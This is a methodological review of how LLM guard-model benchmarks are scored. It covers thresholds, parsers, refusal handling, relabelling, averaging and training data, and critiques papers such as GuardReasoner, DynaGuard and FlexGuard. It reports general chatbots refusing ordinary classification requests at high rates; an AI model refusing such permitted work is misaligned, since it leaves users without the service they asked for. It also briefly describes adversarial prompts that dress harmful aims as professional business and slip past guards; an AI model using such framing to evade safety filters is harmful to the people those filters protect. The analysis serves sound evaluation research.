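A fairer method is to choose an acceptable false-positive rate in advance, such as 1%, and set every guard to it. The tester runs each guard on validation texts known to be safe and sets its threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. The tester then measures the guard's recall on separate test data. Because each guard has its own threshold, the comparison isn't skewed if one tends to give higher probabilities than another.

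Guards that look similar by other measures can differ a lot at a low false-positive rate. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) introduces a detector that uses the probabilities of the first word of a chatbot's reply. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on ToxicChat, the detector caught 42.5% of toxic prompts, while Llama Guard caught 5.3%. But a rate that low is hard to measure. If the test used the evaluation half of ToxicChat, 0.1% of its safe prompts is about five prompts (own calculation), so a few unusual ones could change the result.

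*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares ResponseGuard, which gives a probability without written reasoning, with a version of GuardReasoner that also reads images. Their average F1 scores on responses are close, at 77.3 and 76.6. But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores are almost exactly 0 or 1, which leaves hardly any thresholds to choose from. When false positives are limited to 1%, the reasoning guard keeps only about a tenth of its recall.

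The probability of a reasoning guard's final word may be a poor measure of its confidence. Running the guard several times and using the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score would probably not help much, because two runs on the same text disagreed in only 2.5% of cases in Na's data. Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at the same 1% limit, so the size of its advantage there is unclear.

The choice of false-positive limit can also favour one of the systems compared. A low limit suits guards with finely graded scores, and a researcher could try several limits and report the most flattering one. Na argues that companies run guards at low false-positive rates to avoid blocking harmless messages, which makes 1% a reasonable choice. ResponseGuard's own streaming test used a far more lenient limit. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were complete, but it also interrupted 28.5%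 of harmless ones.

Setting a low false-alarm rate accurately requires many safe validation texts. At a 1% rate, 1,000 texts should produce about ten false alarms, and chance typically changes that count by about three, or 30%. With 10,000 texts, the expected count is 100 and the typical variation is about ten, or 10%.

### When tuning a competitor's threshold goes wrong

Researchers can also use validation data to find the threshold with the best F1. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for competing guards as well as its own, which gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. Its benchmark, FlexBench, sorts texts into five severity levels and has three strictness standards. The strict standard allows only benign texts, the moderate one also allows low-risk texts, and the loose one allows moderate-risk texts too. For each standard, *FlexGuard* used a validation set of 400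 items to choose a new threshold for every open guard that answers safe or unsafe.

The table shows the F1 scores on responses. We calculated the last row ourselves, using the fact that half of the items are benign and the rest are split equally among the other four levels.

| System | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 75.81 | 82.68 | 82.38 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 69.16 | 81.16 | 79.52 |
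| Llama Guard 3 | 66.67 | 70.48 | 69.65 |
| WildGuard | 66.67 | 54.55 | 74.61 |
| A program that flags everything | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 |

WildGuard's first two scores match, to two decimal places, those of a program that flags everything. The search seems to have chosen a threshold so low that WildGuard flagged every response. A better threshold existed for the moderate standard, because the one used for the loose standard would have given WildGuard a score of at least 56.8 there (own calculation). Llama Guard 3 seems to have had the same problem under the strict standard.

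The cause could be probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, as in Na's reasoning guard, or a mistake in reading WildGuard's answer, which has three lines instead of a single verdict. Either way, WildGuard's average of 65.3 on responses is weak evidence of how well it could adapt to a stricter policy. The comparison with Qwen3Guard looks more reliable. FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 1.5 to 6.7 points on responses. On prompts, it leads by 1 point under the strict standard and 11 under the loose one.

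On public test sets, Ding and colleagues tuned the threshold only for their own guard, FlexGuard. They set it using validation data where it existed and at 40 elsewhere, and they used the competitors' ordinary verdicts. They report Qwen3Guard's results in each of its two modes. With the better mode on each test set, Qwen3Guard would average 85.7 on prompts, compared with about 84 for FlexGuard (own calculation).

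On responses, the paper reports an average of 88.3 for FlexGuard, but the six scores beside it average 87.6. Unless one of them is a misprint, FlexGuard is level with Qwen3Guard's loose mode and slightly behind the 88.2 that Qwen3Guard would average if its better mode were used for each test set. FlexGuard's main advantage is its performance when the standard changes, which the public test sets don't measure.

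### The case for default settings

Researchers who leave competitors at their default settings can argue that users get the same settings. Many companies install a guard as delivered and have no labelled examples for choosing a threshold. The guard's makers also know it best and presumably chose a sensible default. A guard that works well without adjustment is more useful to these companies, so the right score for them is the one at the default setting, not the F1 at a best threshold they would never find.

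The argument requires the new guard to use a default as well, and that default can be chosen using the test results. Ding and colleagues write that a threshold of 40 worked well across the datasets in their experiments. The threshold also has a justification independent of those results, since they trained the guard to score safe texts below 40 and unsafe ones above it. Still, the developers of older guards had to choose their defaults before these experiments, without seeing how their guards would score.

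Many users also change the settings. OpenAI's service returns a probability for each category of harm alongside its default verdict. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page of documentation from Mozilla.ai, describes a tool that lets developers add their own threshold to the service. Platforms also have different policies. Ding and colleagues point out that X allows consensual adult content if it is properly labeled, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content. A default that suits one will be wrong for the other, so a large platform has good reason to choose its own settings.

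A default score is therefore good evidence of how a product performs as installed, but weak evidence that one model recognises harm better than another. In LMSYS's test, OpenAI's service scored 20.6 mainly because its default verdict missed 88% of the toxic prompts. A company that took this to mean that the model recognises harm poorly might replace the service when it only needed to lower the threshold. If papers also reported recall at one or two false-positive rates chosen in advance, readers could tell whether a low score came from the model or from its threshold.

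## Unreadable answers, refusals and corrected labels

Many guard models output text, and a program called a parser has to turn that text into a label before anyone can compute an F1 score. A parser typically searches the output for a field name, such as "Response Safety", and reads the word after it. If the model omits the field or spells it differently, the parser finds nothing, even when a person could easily tell which label the output implied.

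In an extreme case from a neighbouring field, Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, tested a small language model that classifies security logs by type of threat. Their strict parser looked for "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type", so all 50 answers counted as wrong and accuracy was 0%. A more tolerant parser gave 76% on the same outputs. Both parsers could read a second field, severity, and gave 58% accuracy on it. Claude Sonnet scored 88% on threat type with the tolerant parser, so the strict one would have turned a 12-point gap between the models into an 88-point gap. The tolerant parser also merged detailed answers into broad categories, so correcting the field name alone might have recovered less than 76%.

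A parser can also find the right word but assign it the wrong meaning. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, the documentation for part of its guardrail software, describes a function that takes "yes" to mean unsafe. In the software's fact-checking step, "yes" means safe, so the code has to reverse the function's result. A tester who reused the function there without reversing the result would get every yes-or-no verdict backwards.

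### Ways to score an unreadable answer

In an invented example, a guard classifies 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It correctly flags 90 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.90. But the parser can't read 100 of the guard's correct answers, 20 that called a harmful prompt unsafe and 80 that called a harmless prompt safe. The score then depends on how the tester handles those 100 answers.

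| Treatment of the 100 unreadable answers | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ask again, and read them all successfully | 0.90 |
| Drop them | 0.88 |
| Count them as "safe" | 0.78 |
| Count them as "unsafe" | 0.64 |
| Count them as wrong | 0.54 |

Asking the model again measures its judgement best, but it takes more queries and could favour a system that gets more attempts than the others. Dropping unreadable answers can inflate the score of a model that gives them mostly on hard items. To address this, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports a penalised F1 beside the ordinary F1, which leaves out invalid outputs. Invalid outputs were more common when the researchers prompted a model without its chat template, which suggests that some of them came from the set-up.

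Feng and colleagues treated invalid answers most harshly in their tests of AdaGuard, a guard for user-written rules. They counted an invalid answer as a false alarm if the item broke no rule and as a miss if it did. They also required models that list broken rules, including their own, to follow the policy's order, so a correct list in the wrong order was invalid. On their own test set of 1,000 items, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave 103 invalid answers and GPT-5.2 gave two. Gemini's F1 was 70.1 and GPT-5.2's was 79.7. Without the invalid answers, the scores would be 78.8 and 79.8 (own calculation), so nearly all of the gap comes from the answer format.

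A company whose software has to read the answers may reasonably care about their format. But Feng's team trained AdaGuard to produce the required format, with a penalty for malformed answers, and the 8B version gave only eight invalid ones. Its F1 of 88.7 is still well ahead of Gemini's adjusted score. Readers can make this adjustment because the team published the number of invalid answers for every model.

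### NemoGuard's missing verdicts

The only NemoGuard score that Hoover and colleagues couldn't reproduce was 77.5 on WildGuardTest. Their result was 13 points lower. They found that a number of the outputs had a "User Safety" field but lacked the "Response Safety" field they needed.

The prompt may have contributed. NVIDIA publishes a template that asks for "User Safety" first and then, if there is a response to judge, "Response Safety". The NemoGuard prompt that Hoover's team prints begins by asking for both ratings, but its answer format lists only "Response Safety" and the categories of harm. A model trained to begin with "User Safety" might still do so and then stop early. Running the same items with NVIDIA's exact template would test this.

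The team doesn't report how many verdicts were missing or how it scored them. If it counted them as safe and they were spread evenly over the test set, about 29% of the answers would have to lack a verdict to explain the whole gap (own calculation, assuming equal precision and recall). The problem may have varied from run to run, since NemoGuard's F1 on this set had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over three runs, compared with 0.4 for WildGuard.

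With its published score, NemoGuard would trail DynaGuard-8B by 3.3 points on WildGuardTest instead of 16.3. The overall comparison would change much less. NemoGuard's average on the six safety sets would rise from 72.3 to 74.5 (own calculation), compared with 81.1 for DynaGuard-8B. Hoover's team disclosed the mismatch and its apparent cause but kept the lower score in the main table.

### When the model refuses to judge

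Companies train general-purpose chatbots to decline dangerous requests, and a chatbot may also decline when asked only to classify one. When Liu and colleagues compared GuardReasoner with general models, the general models' rejection rates, averaged over three tasks, ranged from 24.75% for GPT-4 to 45.92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team counted these rejections as "harmful," citing fairness, and argued that such high rates make general models less practical as guards.

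This rule can greatly lower a model's score. If the guard in the example above refused to classify another 90 harmless prompts, its false alarms would rise from 10 to 100 and its F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.62. Dropping the refusals would leave the F1 at 0.90.

The rule instead helps the model on harmful items. Every request in SimpleSafetyTests is dangerous, so a model that refused to classify any of them would get a perfect score. Claude, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview all scored 100 on it, but those scores are weak evidence of good judgement.

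The rule makes less sense for refusal detection, where the judge decides whether a chatbot refused a user's request. Liu's team counted a judge's own refusal as a verdict that the chatbot had refused. But a judge is probably most likely to refuse when the chatbot complied and wrote something dangerous, and in those cases the rule records the wrong answer.

The rejection rate alone doesn't show how much refusals lowered a model's score. Gemini's rate was 42.53%, almost as high as Claude's. But its average F1 over the three tasks was 79.9, the highest of any general model, while Claude's was 60.9. Gemini may have refused mostly items for which the assigned label was correct. Liu and colleagues could have settled this by reporting the rates for harmful and harmless items separately.

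Counting refusals as harmful is right if the test is meant to show what a product would do. A company that gets no verdict will often block the message to be safe, and guardrail software can do this automatically. NVIDIA documents a function that returns "harmful" when it can't read a verdict. *Nemotron Content Safety*, a Mozilla.ai documentation page, describes a tool that also treats a missing verdict as a failed check. But that tool records that the cause was a parsing failure, so a tester can separate wrong verdicts from missing ones.

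The same scoring can hide a problem that the tester could have fixed. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, distinguishes refusals written by the model from empty replies that the provider's system returns before the model has answered. A clearer prompt might prevent the refusals, and the empty replies may depend on a filter that the customer can adjust. The benchmark also counts blocked replies as harmful so that no model gains by skipping difficult items, but blocked replies were well under 1% of the total and hardly affected the results. At rates of 25% to 46%, researchers should at least try a second prompt and report what changed.

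The position of the instructions can't be the main cause of the rejections in Liu's set-up, because Claude had a system prompt and still had the highest rejection rate. For Gemini and o1-preview, the team put the instructions in the user's message instead of a separate system prompt, which could make the dangerous text look like a real request.

Testers also need a reliable way to recognise refusals. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, searches the first 20 characters of an output for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". The researchers checked by hand that their list was complete for their task. On a classification task, the same search would count "I'm sorry, but this is harmful" as a refusal, even though it contains a verdict.

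### Baselines tested on a small sample

A team may not be able to afford to run an expensive model on thousands of items. Liu and colleagues write that they tested o1-preview and QwQ, two models that reason at length before answering, on 5% of each test set, with a minimum of 100 items. That comes to about 143 items for ToxicChat, 151 for BeaverTails and 100 for each of the others. They ran GuardReasoner on the full sets.

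An F1 score from a small sample is imprecise, mainly because the sample may contain few harmful items. If a guard makes T correct detections and E errors (false positives and false negatives combined), the standard deviation of its F1 is roughly 2√(TE(T+E))/(2T+E)². In a sample of 100, the guard in the first section, with an F1 of 0.73, would make about 8 correct detections and 6 errors, so the standard deviation would be 11 points, compared with 3.4 points for the full 1,000 items (own calculation).

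The F1 of 57.69 reported for o1-preview on ToxicChat is what 15 correct detections and 22 errors would give. With those counts, the F1 would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. ToxicChat makes up 41% of the weighted average on prompts, so it alone would add 3.3 points of uncertainty to o1-preview's average of 69.4 (own calculation). That is too little to explain GuardReasoner-8B's lead of 11.7 points. But it's unclear from this sample whether o1-preview is worse than GPT-4o, which averaged 70.0 with the plain prompt.

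Some of the scores don't fit the stated sample sizes. F1 is twice the number of correct detections divided by the sum of flagged and harmful items, so a small sample allows only certain values. o1-preview's score of 79.96 on BeaverTails would require more than 500 items, but the stated sample has 151 (own calculation). QwQ's 34.81 on ToxicChat is also impossible with the stated 143 items. The team may have tested more items than it describes, or averaged the scores of several samples. Either would make the results more precise than the calculation above suggests, but readers can't tell by how much.

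A team limited to a sample could also score its own guard on the same items. Both systems would then be tested on the same easy and hard cases, which usually makes the estimated difference between them more precise.

### Correcting the labels one system got wrong

Test sets contain wrong labels, and a guard loses points when it correctly disagrees with one. Liu and colleagues took a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent errors and asked three annotators, who could see the guard's verdict and explanation, to label those items again. The annotators agreed 93.8% of the time and settled the rest by majority vote. Liu and colleagues then rescored several systems with the new labels. The table shows each system's average F1 on prompts.

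| System | Original labels | Corrected labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.09 | 89.92 | 8.83 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 80.76 | 86.91 | 6.15 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 77.68 | 83.80 | 6.12 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 78.00 | 81.28 | 3.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.47 | 69.37 | 0.90 |

GuardReasoner had disagreed with the label on every rechecked item. Since there were only two labels, every change turned one of its errors into a correct answer. If it had agreed with a wrong label, nobody rechecked the item, so it kept the point. Another system gained a point from a change only if it had given the same verdict as GuardReasoner, and otherwise lost one.

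The gains from correcting the labels are largest for GuardReasoner-8B, whose errors the annotators seem to have rechecked, followed by its two smaller versions and then GPT-4o, which generated the reasoning used to train all three. On OpenAI's moderation set, GuardReasoner-8B rose from 72.0 to 83.4, overtaking Llama Guard 3, which fell from 79.7 to 77.7. In refusal detection, GPT-4 led by 0.3 points before the correction and trailed by 5.5 afterwards. The team didn't rescore WildGuard, the closest competitor among the dedicated guard models on that task.

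The choice of items may matter less than what the annotators see. Suppose two guards each judge 90% of 1,000 items correctly and make their mistakes independently. The test has 50 wrong labels, and annotators recheck only guard A's apparent errors.

| Accuracy | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Annotators make no mistakes | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| Annotators accept a fifth of guard A's real mistakes | 92.4% | 88.1% |

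Guard A's advantage would be less than 1 point if the annotators made no errors, but more than 4 points if its explanations led them to accept some of its mistakes. High agreement among the annotators doesn't rule this out, because the same explanation could have misled all three.

GuardReasoner-8B originally missed one of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, and its score rose to 100 after the correction, so the annotators must have relabelled that request as harmless (own calculation). They may have been right, but the change deserves a second look because SimpleSafetyTests was designed to contain plainly dangerous requests.

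Liu and colleagues used the relabelling exercise to show that GuardReasoner's explanations help people find bad labels, and their main comparison uses the original labels. They concede that asking people whether they agree with a prediction after reading its explanation is a crude test. Even a fair recheck might have helped Llama Guard 3 only a little if it really is the weaker guard. But the corrected scores can't show how much of GuardReasoner's larger lead is real.

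A symmetric recheck would include every item on which any compared system disagrees with the label. In the example above, annotators would review about 230 items instead of 140. They would find nearly all the wrong labels, and if they made no mistakes, both guards would score about 90%. They should work from the written definition of harm without seeing any system's verdict or explanation. They should also review a random sample of the items on which every system agrees with the label, since all the systems may share a mistake. With 20 systems, most items might have at least one system that disagrees with the label, and rechecking a random sample of the whole test set would take less work.

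## Choice of benchmarks, averages and training data

The ranking in a results table can mislead even when every score is accurate, because the authors choose the test sets, the averaging method, the competing systems named in the abstract and their own system's training data.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argued that a method can look better than its rivals because it happens to suit the tests that a research community has adopted. They reanalysed results from four collections of tests, including SuperGLUE, which averages scores on eight language tasks. They re-ranked 55 models using every possible selection of those tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 selections gave different orders for the top three places.

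Many of those 55 models were variants of the Transformer, so some probably had such similar scores that a small change could reorder them. But rankings also disagreed when the models differed more. The researchers tested 32 image models on the 19 tasks in the VTAB collection and compared each task's ranking with the overall ranking. The average Kendall correlation was about 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At 0.60, two rankings disagree about one pair of models in five (own calculation). On a few tasks the correlation was negative, meaning that models that did well on them tended to do badly overall.

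The averaging method can also change how systems rank. On a set of 46 Atari games, learning methods ranked differently by mean score than by median score, because a few games with very high scores dominate the mean. A plain average also gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely, and it counts a skill twice if two tasks test it.

Dehghani and colleagues partly blame reviewers for the problem, because they often ask for results on popular tests. Fields with no standard tests, such as recommender systems, have the opposite problem. Researchers there can choose the datasets, the metric and the way of splitting the data, and may unknowingly end up with a set-up that fits their model. Papers on guard models fall somewhere in between, since they keep using the same dozen or so test sets but each team picks its own combination.

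More recently, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tried to measure how many test sets are enough. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, they took large benchmarks from three fields, used various methods to pick small subsets of the datasets, and checked how well each subset reproduced the full ranking. Their target was a Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of at least 0.90. For 31 language models on 57 tasks, a typical selection method needed five or six tasks to reach the target on average, but 12 to reach it reliably. For recommender systems, it needed 15 datasets on average, and no method reached the target reliably with 20.

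A subset of tasks can rank systems in roughly the right order and still put the wrong one first. When Gusev and Zaytsev chose between 2 and 20 of the language tasks at random, the correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.93. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the true winner always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, averaged only 0.64 (own calculation). Guard papers may have the same problem, since they tend to use about six test sets and emphasize first place.

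The kind of dataset can matter as much as the number of datasets. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a death, and finds that their ranks shift markedly between datasets with fewer than 5,000 records and larger ones.

None of these studies assumes that anyone chose the tests to win, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that authors can cherry-pick both the competitors and the benchmarks they report. *GardenBench* (2026) similarly complains that companies can publish only the benchmarks on which a new model does well. Readers cannot tell how many results went unpublished. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore requires researchers to justify every benchmark and metric they choose, and says that use in earlier papers is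 not a sufficient reason to choose a metric.

### How weighting changes GuardReasoner's lead

Dehghani and colleagues' approach to SuperGLUE also works on a single table of guard model results. Liu and colleagues report that GuardReasoner-8B leads WildGuard by 3.10 points in average F1 on harmful prompts, with each of the six test sets weighted by its number of items. The last column below shows the F1 difference on each test set multiplied by that set's weight (own calculation).

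| Test set | Items | Weight | GuardReasoner-8B | WildGuard | Difference | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 40.8% | 78.79 | 70.80 | +7.99 | +3.26 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,756 | 25.1% | 89.17 | 88.90 | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 1,680 | 24.0% | 72.00 | 72.10 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Aegis | 359 | 5.1% | 90.18 | 89.40 | +0.78 | +0.04 |
| HarmBench | 239 | 3.4% | 91.86 | 98.90 | −7.04 | −0.24 |
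| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 1.4% | 99.50 | 99.50 | 0 | 0 |

GuardReasoner would not lead WildGuard without ToxicChat. If all six benchmarks counted equally, GuardReasoner would lead by 0.32 points. Without ToxicChat, WildGuard would lead by 1.22 points with equal weights and by 0.27 with the original weights. Leaving out HarmBench instead would give GuardReasoner an equal-weight lead of 1.79 points (own calculations).

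There are 63 ways to select one or more of the six sets. With equal weights, GuardReasoner-8B leads in 44 of them, WildGuard in 18, and they tie in one (own calculation). GuardReasoner therefore has the better claim to first place on prompts, but its margin would not survive most changes to the list of sets.

Liu and colleagues explain that they weighted the sets by size because they range from about 100 items to 3,000. This is sensible because a large set usually gives a more precise score, and with equal weights one prompt in SimpleSafetyTests would count as much as 28 in ToxicChat.

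However, ToxicChat measures F1 less precisely than its number of items suggests, because F1 depends mostly on the harmful items. If the 2,853 prompts come from ToxicChat's evaluation half, at most about 365 of them are toxic. All 239 HarmBench prompts are harmful. ToxicChat has 12 times HarmBench's weight but, in that case, at most about one and a half times as many harmful prompts (own calculation).

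The right weights depend on who is using the average. ToxicChat's prompts come from real users, so a company with a similar product could reasonably give it the most weight. A company more worried about plainly harmful requests might look first at HarmBench, where WildGuard missed 5 of the 239 prompts and GuardReasoner-8B missed 36 (own calculation). Weighting by sample size reflects neither concern, because the size of each set mostly depends on how much data its creators could collect and label.

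GuardReasoner's lead on responses is sturdier. It beats WildGuard by 3.27 points with the published weights and by 2.13 with equal ones (own calculation).

### When the authors' own benchmark joins the average

Adding a test set to an average can change which model ranks first. Hoover and colleagues tested DynaGuard on six existing safety sets and on DynaBench, a set of business rules they built. They report one average for the six safety sets and another for all seven. GuardReasoner-8B leads DynaGuard-8B on the safety average, 81.5 to 81.1, but DynaGuard-8B leads on the overall average, 79.7 to 71.6.

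Most of the printed averages leave out BeaverTails, one of the six safety sets, but three rows include it. The table below includes it in every system's average (own calculation).

| System | Six safety sets | DynaBench | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 82.5 | 22.0 | 73.8 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7 | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| WildGuard | 80.6 | 20.9 | 72.1 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 79.5 | 65.2 | 77.4 |

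On the six safety sets, GuardReasoner-8B and DynaGuard-8B win three each, and no gap is larger than 3.9 points. On DynaBench, DynaGuard leads by 51.1 points, which alone shifts the seven-set average by 7.3 points in its favor. GuardReasoner would have to lead by 8.5 points on each of the other six sets to make up for it. Counting wins instead would give DynaGuard a much less impressive lead of four sets to three.

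Two claims in the paper depend on the choice of average. Hoover and colleagues write that DynaGuard-1.7B outperforms all existing guard models. It does on the overall average, but GuardReasoner-8B and WildGuard both beat it on the safety sets. The abstract also states that DynaGuard surpasses older guards on traditional safety categories. DynaGuard-8B beats most of them, but not GuardReasoner-8B.

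DynaGuard's inclusion of DynaBench is reasonable because the model is meant to enforce rules written by its users, which the six safety sets don't measure. The rules in the test set are also separate from those in the training set, the test scenarios were partly written by hand, and the safety average has its own column. GuardReasoner's overall average would be 78.0 with its better DynaBench score (51.1, without written reasoning), still below DynaGuard's (own calculation).

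Averaging the two kinds of task is a problem. The 80.4 doesn't help a company that wants only a safety filter, and the 73.1 is the relevant score for one that wants to enforce a refund policy. The overall average would be useful only to a company that cares about business rules exactly one sixth as much as it cares about six overlapping measures of safety.

### The rival in the abstract

Many readers see only a paper's abstract. The abstract of *GuardReasoner* reports that its 8B model beats GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt by 5.74% and Llama Guard 3 by 20.84%. The paper's averages over its three tasks (harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals) show which competitors came closer.

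| System | Average F1 | GuardReasoner-8B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 84.09 | – |
| WildGuard | 81.96 | 2.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.94 | 4.15 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 79.85 | 4.24 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 79.57 | 4.52 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 78.62 | 5.47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 63.25 | 20.84 |

The lead over GPT-4o is 5.47, not 5.74, so somebody probably swapped two digits. More importantly, the abstract omits WildGuard, the closest competitor. Weighting the test sets equally within each task would shrink the lead over WildGuard further, to 0.7 points, or to 1.0 after correcting the WildGuard refusal score that the team seems to have miscopied (own calculations).

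Liu and colleagues had reasons for naming GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3. GPT-4o generated the reasoning they used to train GuardReasoner, and a small model beating its teacher is an interesting result. Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner-8B both started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so a different base model can't explain the gap between them.

Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and has no separate label for refusals, yet refusal detection makes up a third of the average used to compare it with GuardReasoner-8B. GuardReasoner-8B leads by 33.6 points on that task, which accounts for more than half of its 20.84-point average lead. On the two tasks that Llama Guard 3 was built for, the average lead is 14.4 points (own calculation), which is still large and would have been a fairer number for the abstract.

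In the DynaGuard abstract, Hoover and colleagues describe their guard as competitive with frontier reasoning models on user-written rules, but the only commercial general-purpose model in their main table is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o.

An abstract has room for only a few numbers, so it can't be expected to list 22 competitors. If it calls a method the best and has room for only one margin, it should give the margin over the strongest competitor, because the claim depends on that comparison.

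### Training on the test's own training split

Many test sets come with a training split, a separate batch of items that the same people collected and labelled in the same way. Training a guard on this split is normal practice, and the guard still hasn't seen the test items. However, it has learned how these annotators label borderline cases, which gives it an advantage over a competitor tested without such training.

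The Qwen3-4B experiment by Hoover and colleagues shows how large the advantage can be. The trained versions differ only in their training data. The table gives their F1 scores on DynaBench and WildGuard's test set.

| Training data | WildGuard's test set | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Four safety sets, including WildGuard's training split | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench's training split | 68.0 | 75.4 |
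| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

A model trained on the matching data scored 42 points higher on DynaBench and 12 points higher on WildGuard's test set than one given the same amount of training on the other kind of data. Some of this gain is real skill, since a model that has practised applying rules ought to be better at it. In the team's favour, training on business rules alone raised the score on WildGuard's test set by 27 points, although those rules cover no standard safety categories.

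The same question arises for GuardReasoner, whose training data includes the training splits of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. SafeRLHF also appears on one of the paper's two lists of training data. The two harm tasks use 11 test sets, counting prompts and responses separately, and six of these match a dataset on the lists. GuardReasoner-8B beats WildGuard on all six, by 3.5 points on average. It does not beat WildGuard on any of the other five, and trails by 1.7 points on average (own calculation). WildGuard had the same advantage on its own test data, because its makers trained it on the matching training split.

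Another table in the same paper weakens this apparently strong evidence that training splits explain GuardReasoner's lead. Liu and colleagues trained models on four amounts of data and present the results as evidence that more data helps. The three smaller amounts each equal the full total minus one dataset, either BeaverTails, Aegis or ToxicChat (own calculation), so the table in effect shows what happens when each dataset is left out.

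Removing ToxicChat's split from the training data lowered GuardReasoner-8B's average on prompts from 80.35 to 80.13. ToxicChat makes up 41% of that average, so if the other scores stayed the same, the model's ToxicChat score fell by about half a point. GuardReasoner-8B leads WildGuard on ToxicChat by eight points. Removing BeaverTails lowered the average by 2.5 points, even though none of the six prompt sets comes from BeaverTails.

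These runs suggest that training on ToxicChat's split explains little of the lead on ToxicChat, although they come from before the final stage of training and an average can hide changes that cancel out. The more varied training data, the written reasoning or the newer base model may matter more. Comparing which test sets a guard wins can point to a training advantage, but removing the data and retraining is a much better test.

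In *ShieldGemma*, Google's researchers compared their model with GPT-4 on individual types of harm, and conceded that theirs had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same pool. They had selected 15,000 examples from that pool, most of which was generated by a language model, and had human raters label them. They used 10,500 for training and 4,500 for testing.

GPT-4 classified 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment, which the researchers took as a sign that it is weak at telling harms apart. However, hate speech aimed at a person often is harassment, and in this test a guard lost credit for labeling it that way unless the raters had chosen both labels. ShieldGemma may have learned where Google's raters drew that line from the thousands of examples it was trained on, while GPT-4 had only a written definition.

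ShieldGemma's lead over WildGuard fits the same explanation. Its nine-billion-parameter model leads by an average of 7.3 F1 points on Google's own two test sets and 4.3 on the public ones (own calculation). This difference is modest and comes entirely from the response set, so it could also mean that ShieldGemma is better at judging responses.

### Results on prompts that nobody had published

A more serious problem, called contamination, arises if the test items themselves, and not just similar ones, end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because public test sets circulate online and developers train models on huge collections of text. Outsiders can rarely check whether it has happened. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audits how 23 recent model releases reported their multilingual tests, and finds that 87% included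 no analysis of contamination.

Writing new prompts is one way to look for the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025) tests ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Most of the guards were much less accurate on the new prompts, and the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the public prompts, fell by 57 points.

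The two groups of prompts aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless and only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A lenient guard gets credit on the public prompts for letting the many harmless ones through. The last two columns below show the estimated share of harmful prompts each guard caught (own calculation). The estimates are ranges because the paper doesn't report results separately for the ten harmless new prompts.

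| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| A program that flags everything | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

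Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop almost disappears when measured by the share of harmful prompts it caught, which was about a fifth in the public group and probably similar among the new prompts. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real, since the shares they caught among the new prompts were less than half, or only slightly more than half, of their shares in the public group.

The study suggests that contamination or overfitting to public tests may be responsible, but concedes that it can't prove this. Another explanation is that the new prompts are harder. Most of them present a harmful aim as ordinary professional business, whereas many of the public prompts are plainly harmful requests. The study also acknowledges that the new prompts may be biased towards styles its author expected to succeed. Some of them may even deserve to pass. One printed example is merely a question about which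 security measures protect against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably allow. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they may have known the intent behind the prompts, which a guard has to infer.

The new group of prompts also favors strict guards, because it includes only ten harmless prompts and mistakes on those hardly affect the score. The study recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for use against unfamiliar attacks because its accuracy fell least, by 6.5 points. But in the full test, it wrongly flagged or otherwise failed on about a third of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard.

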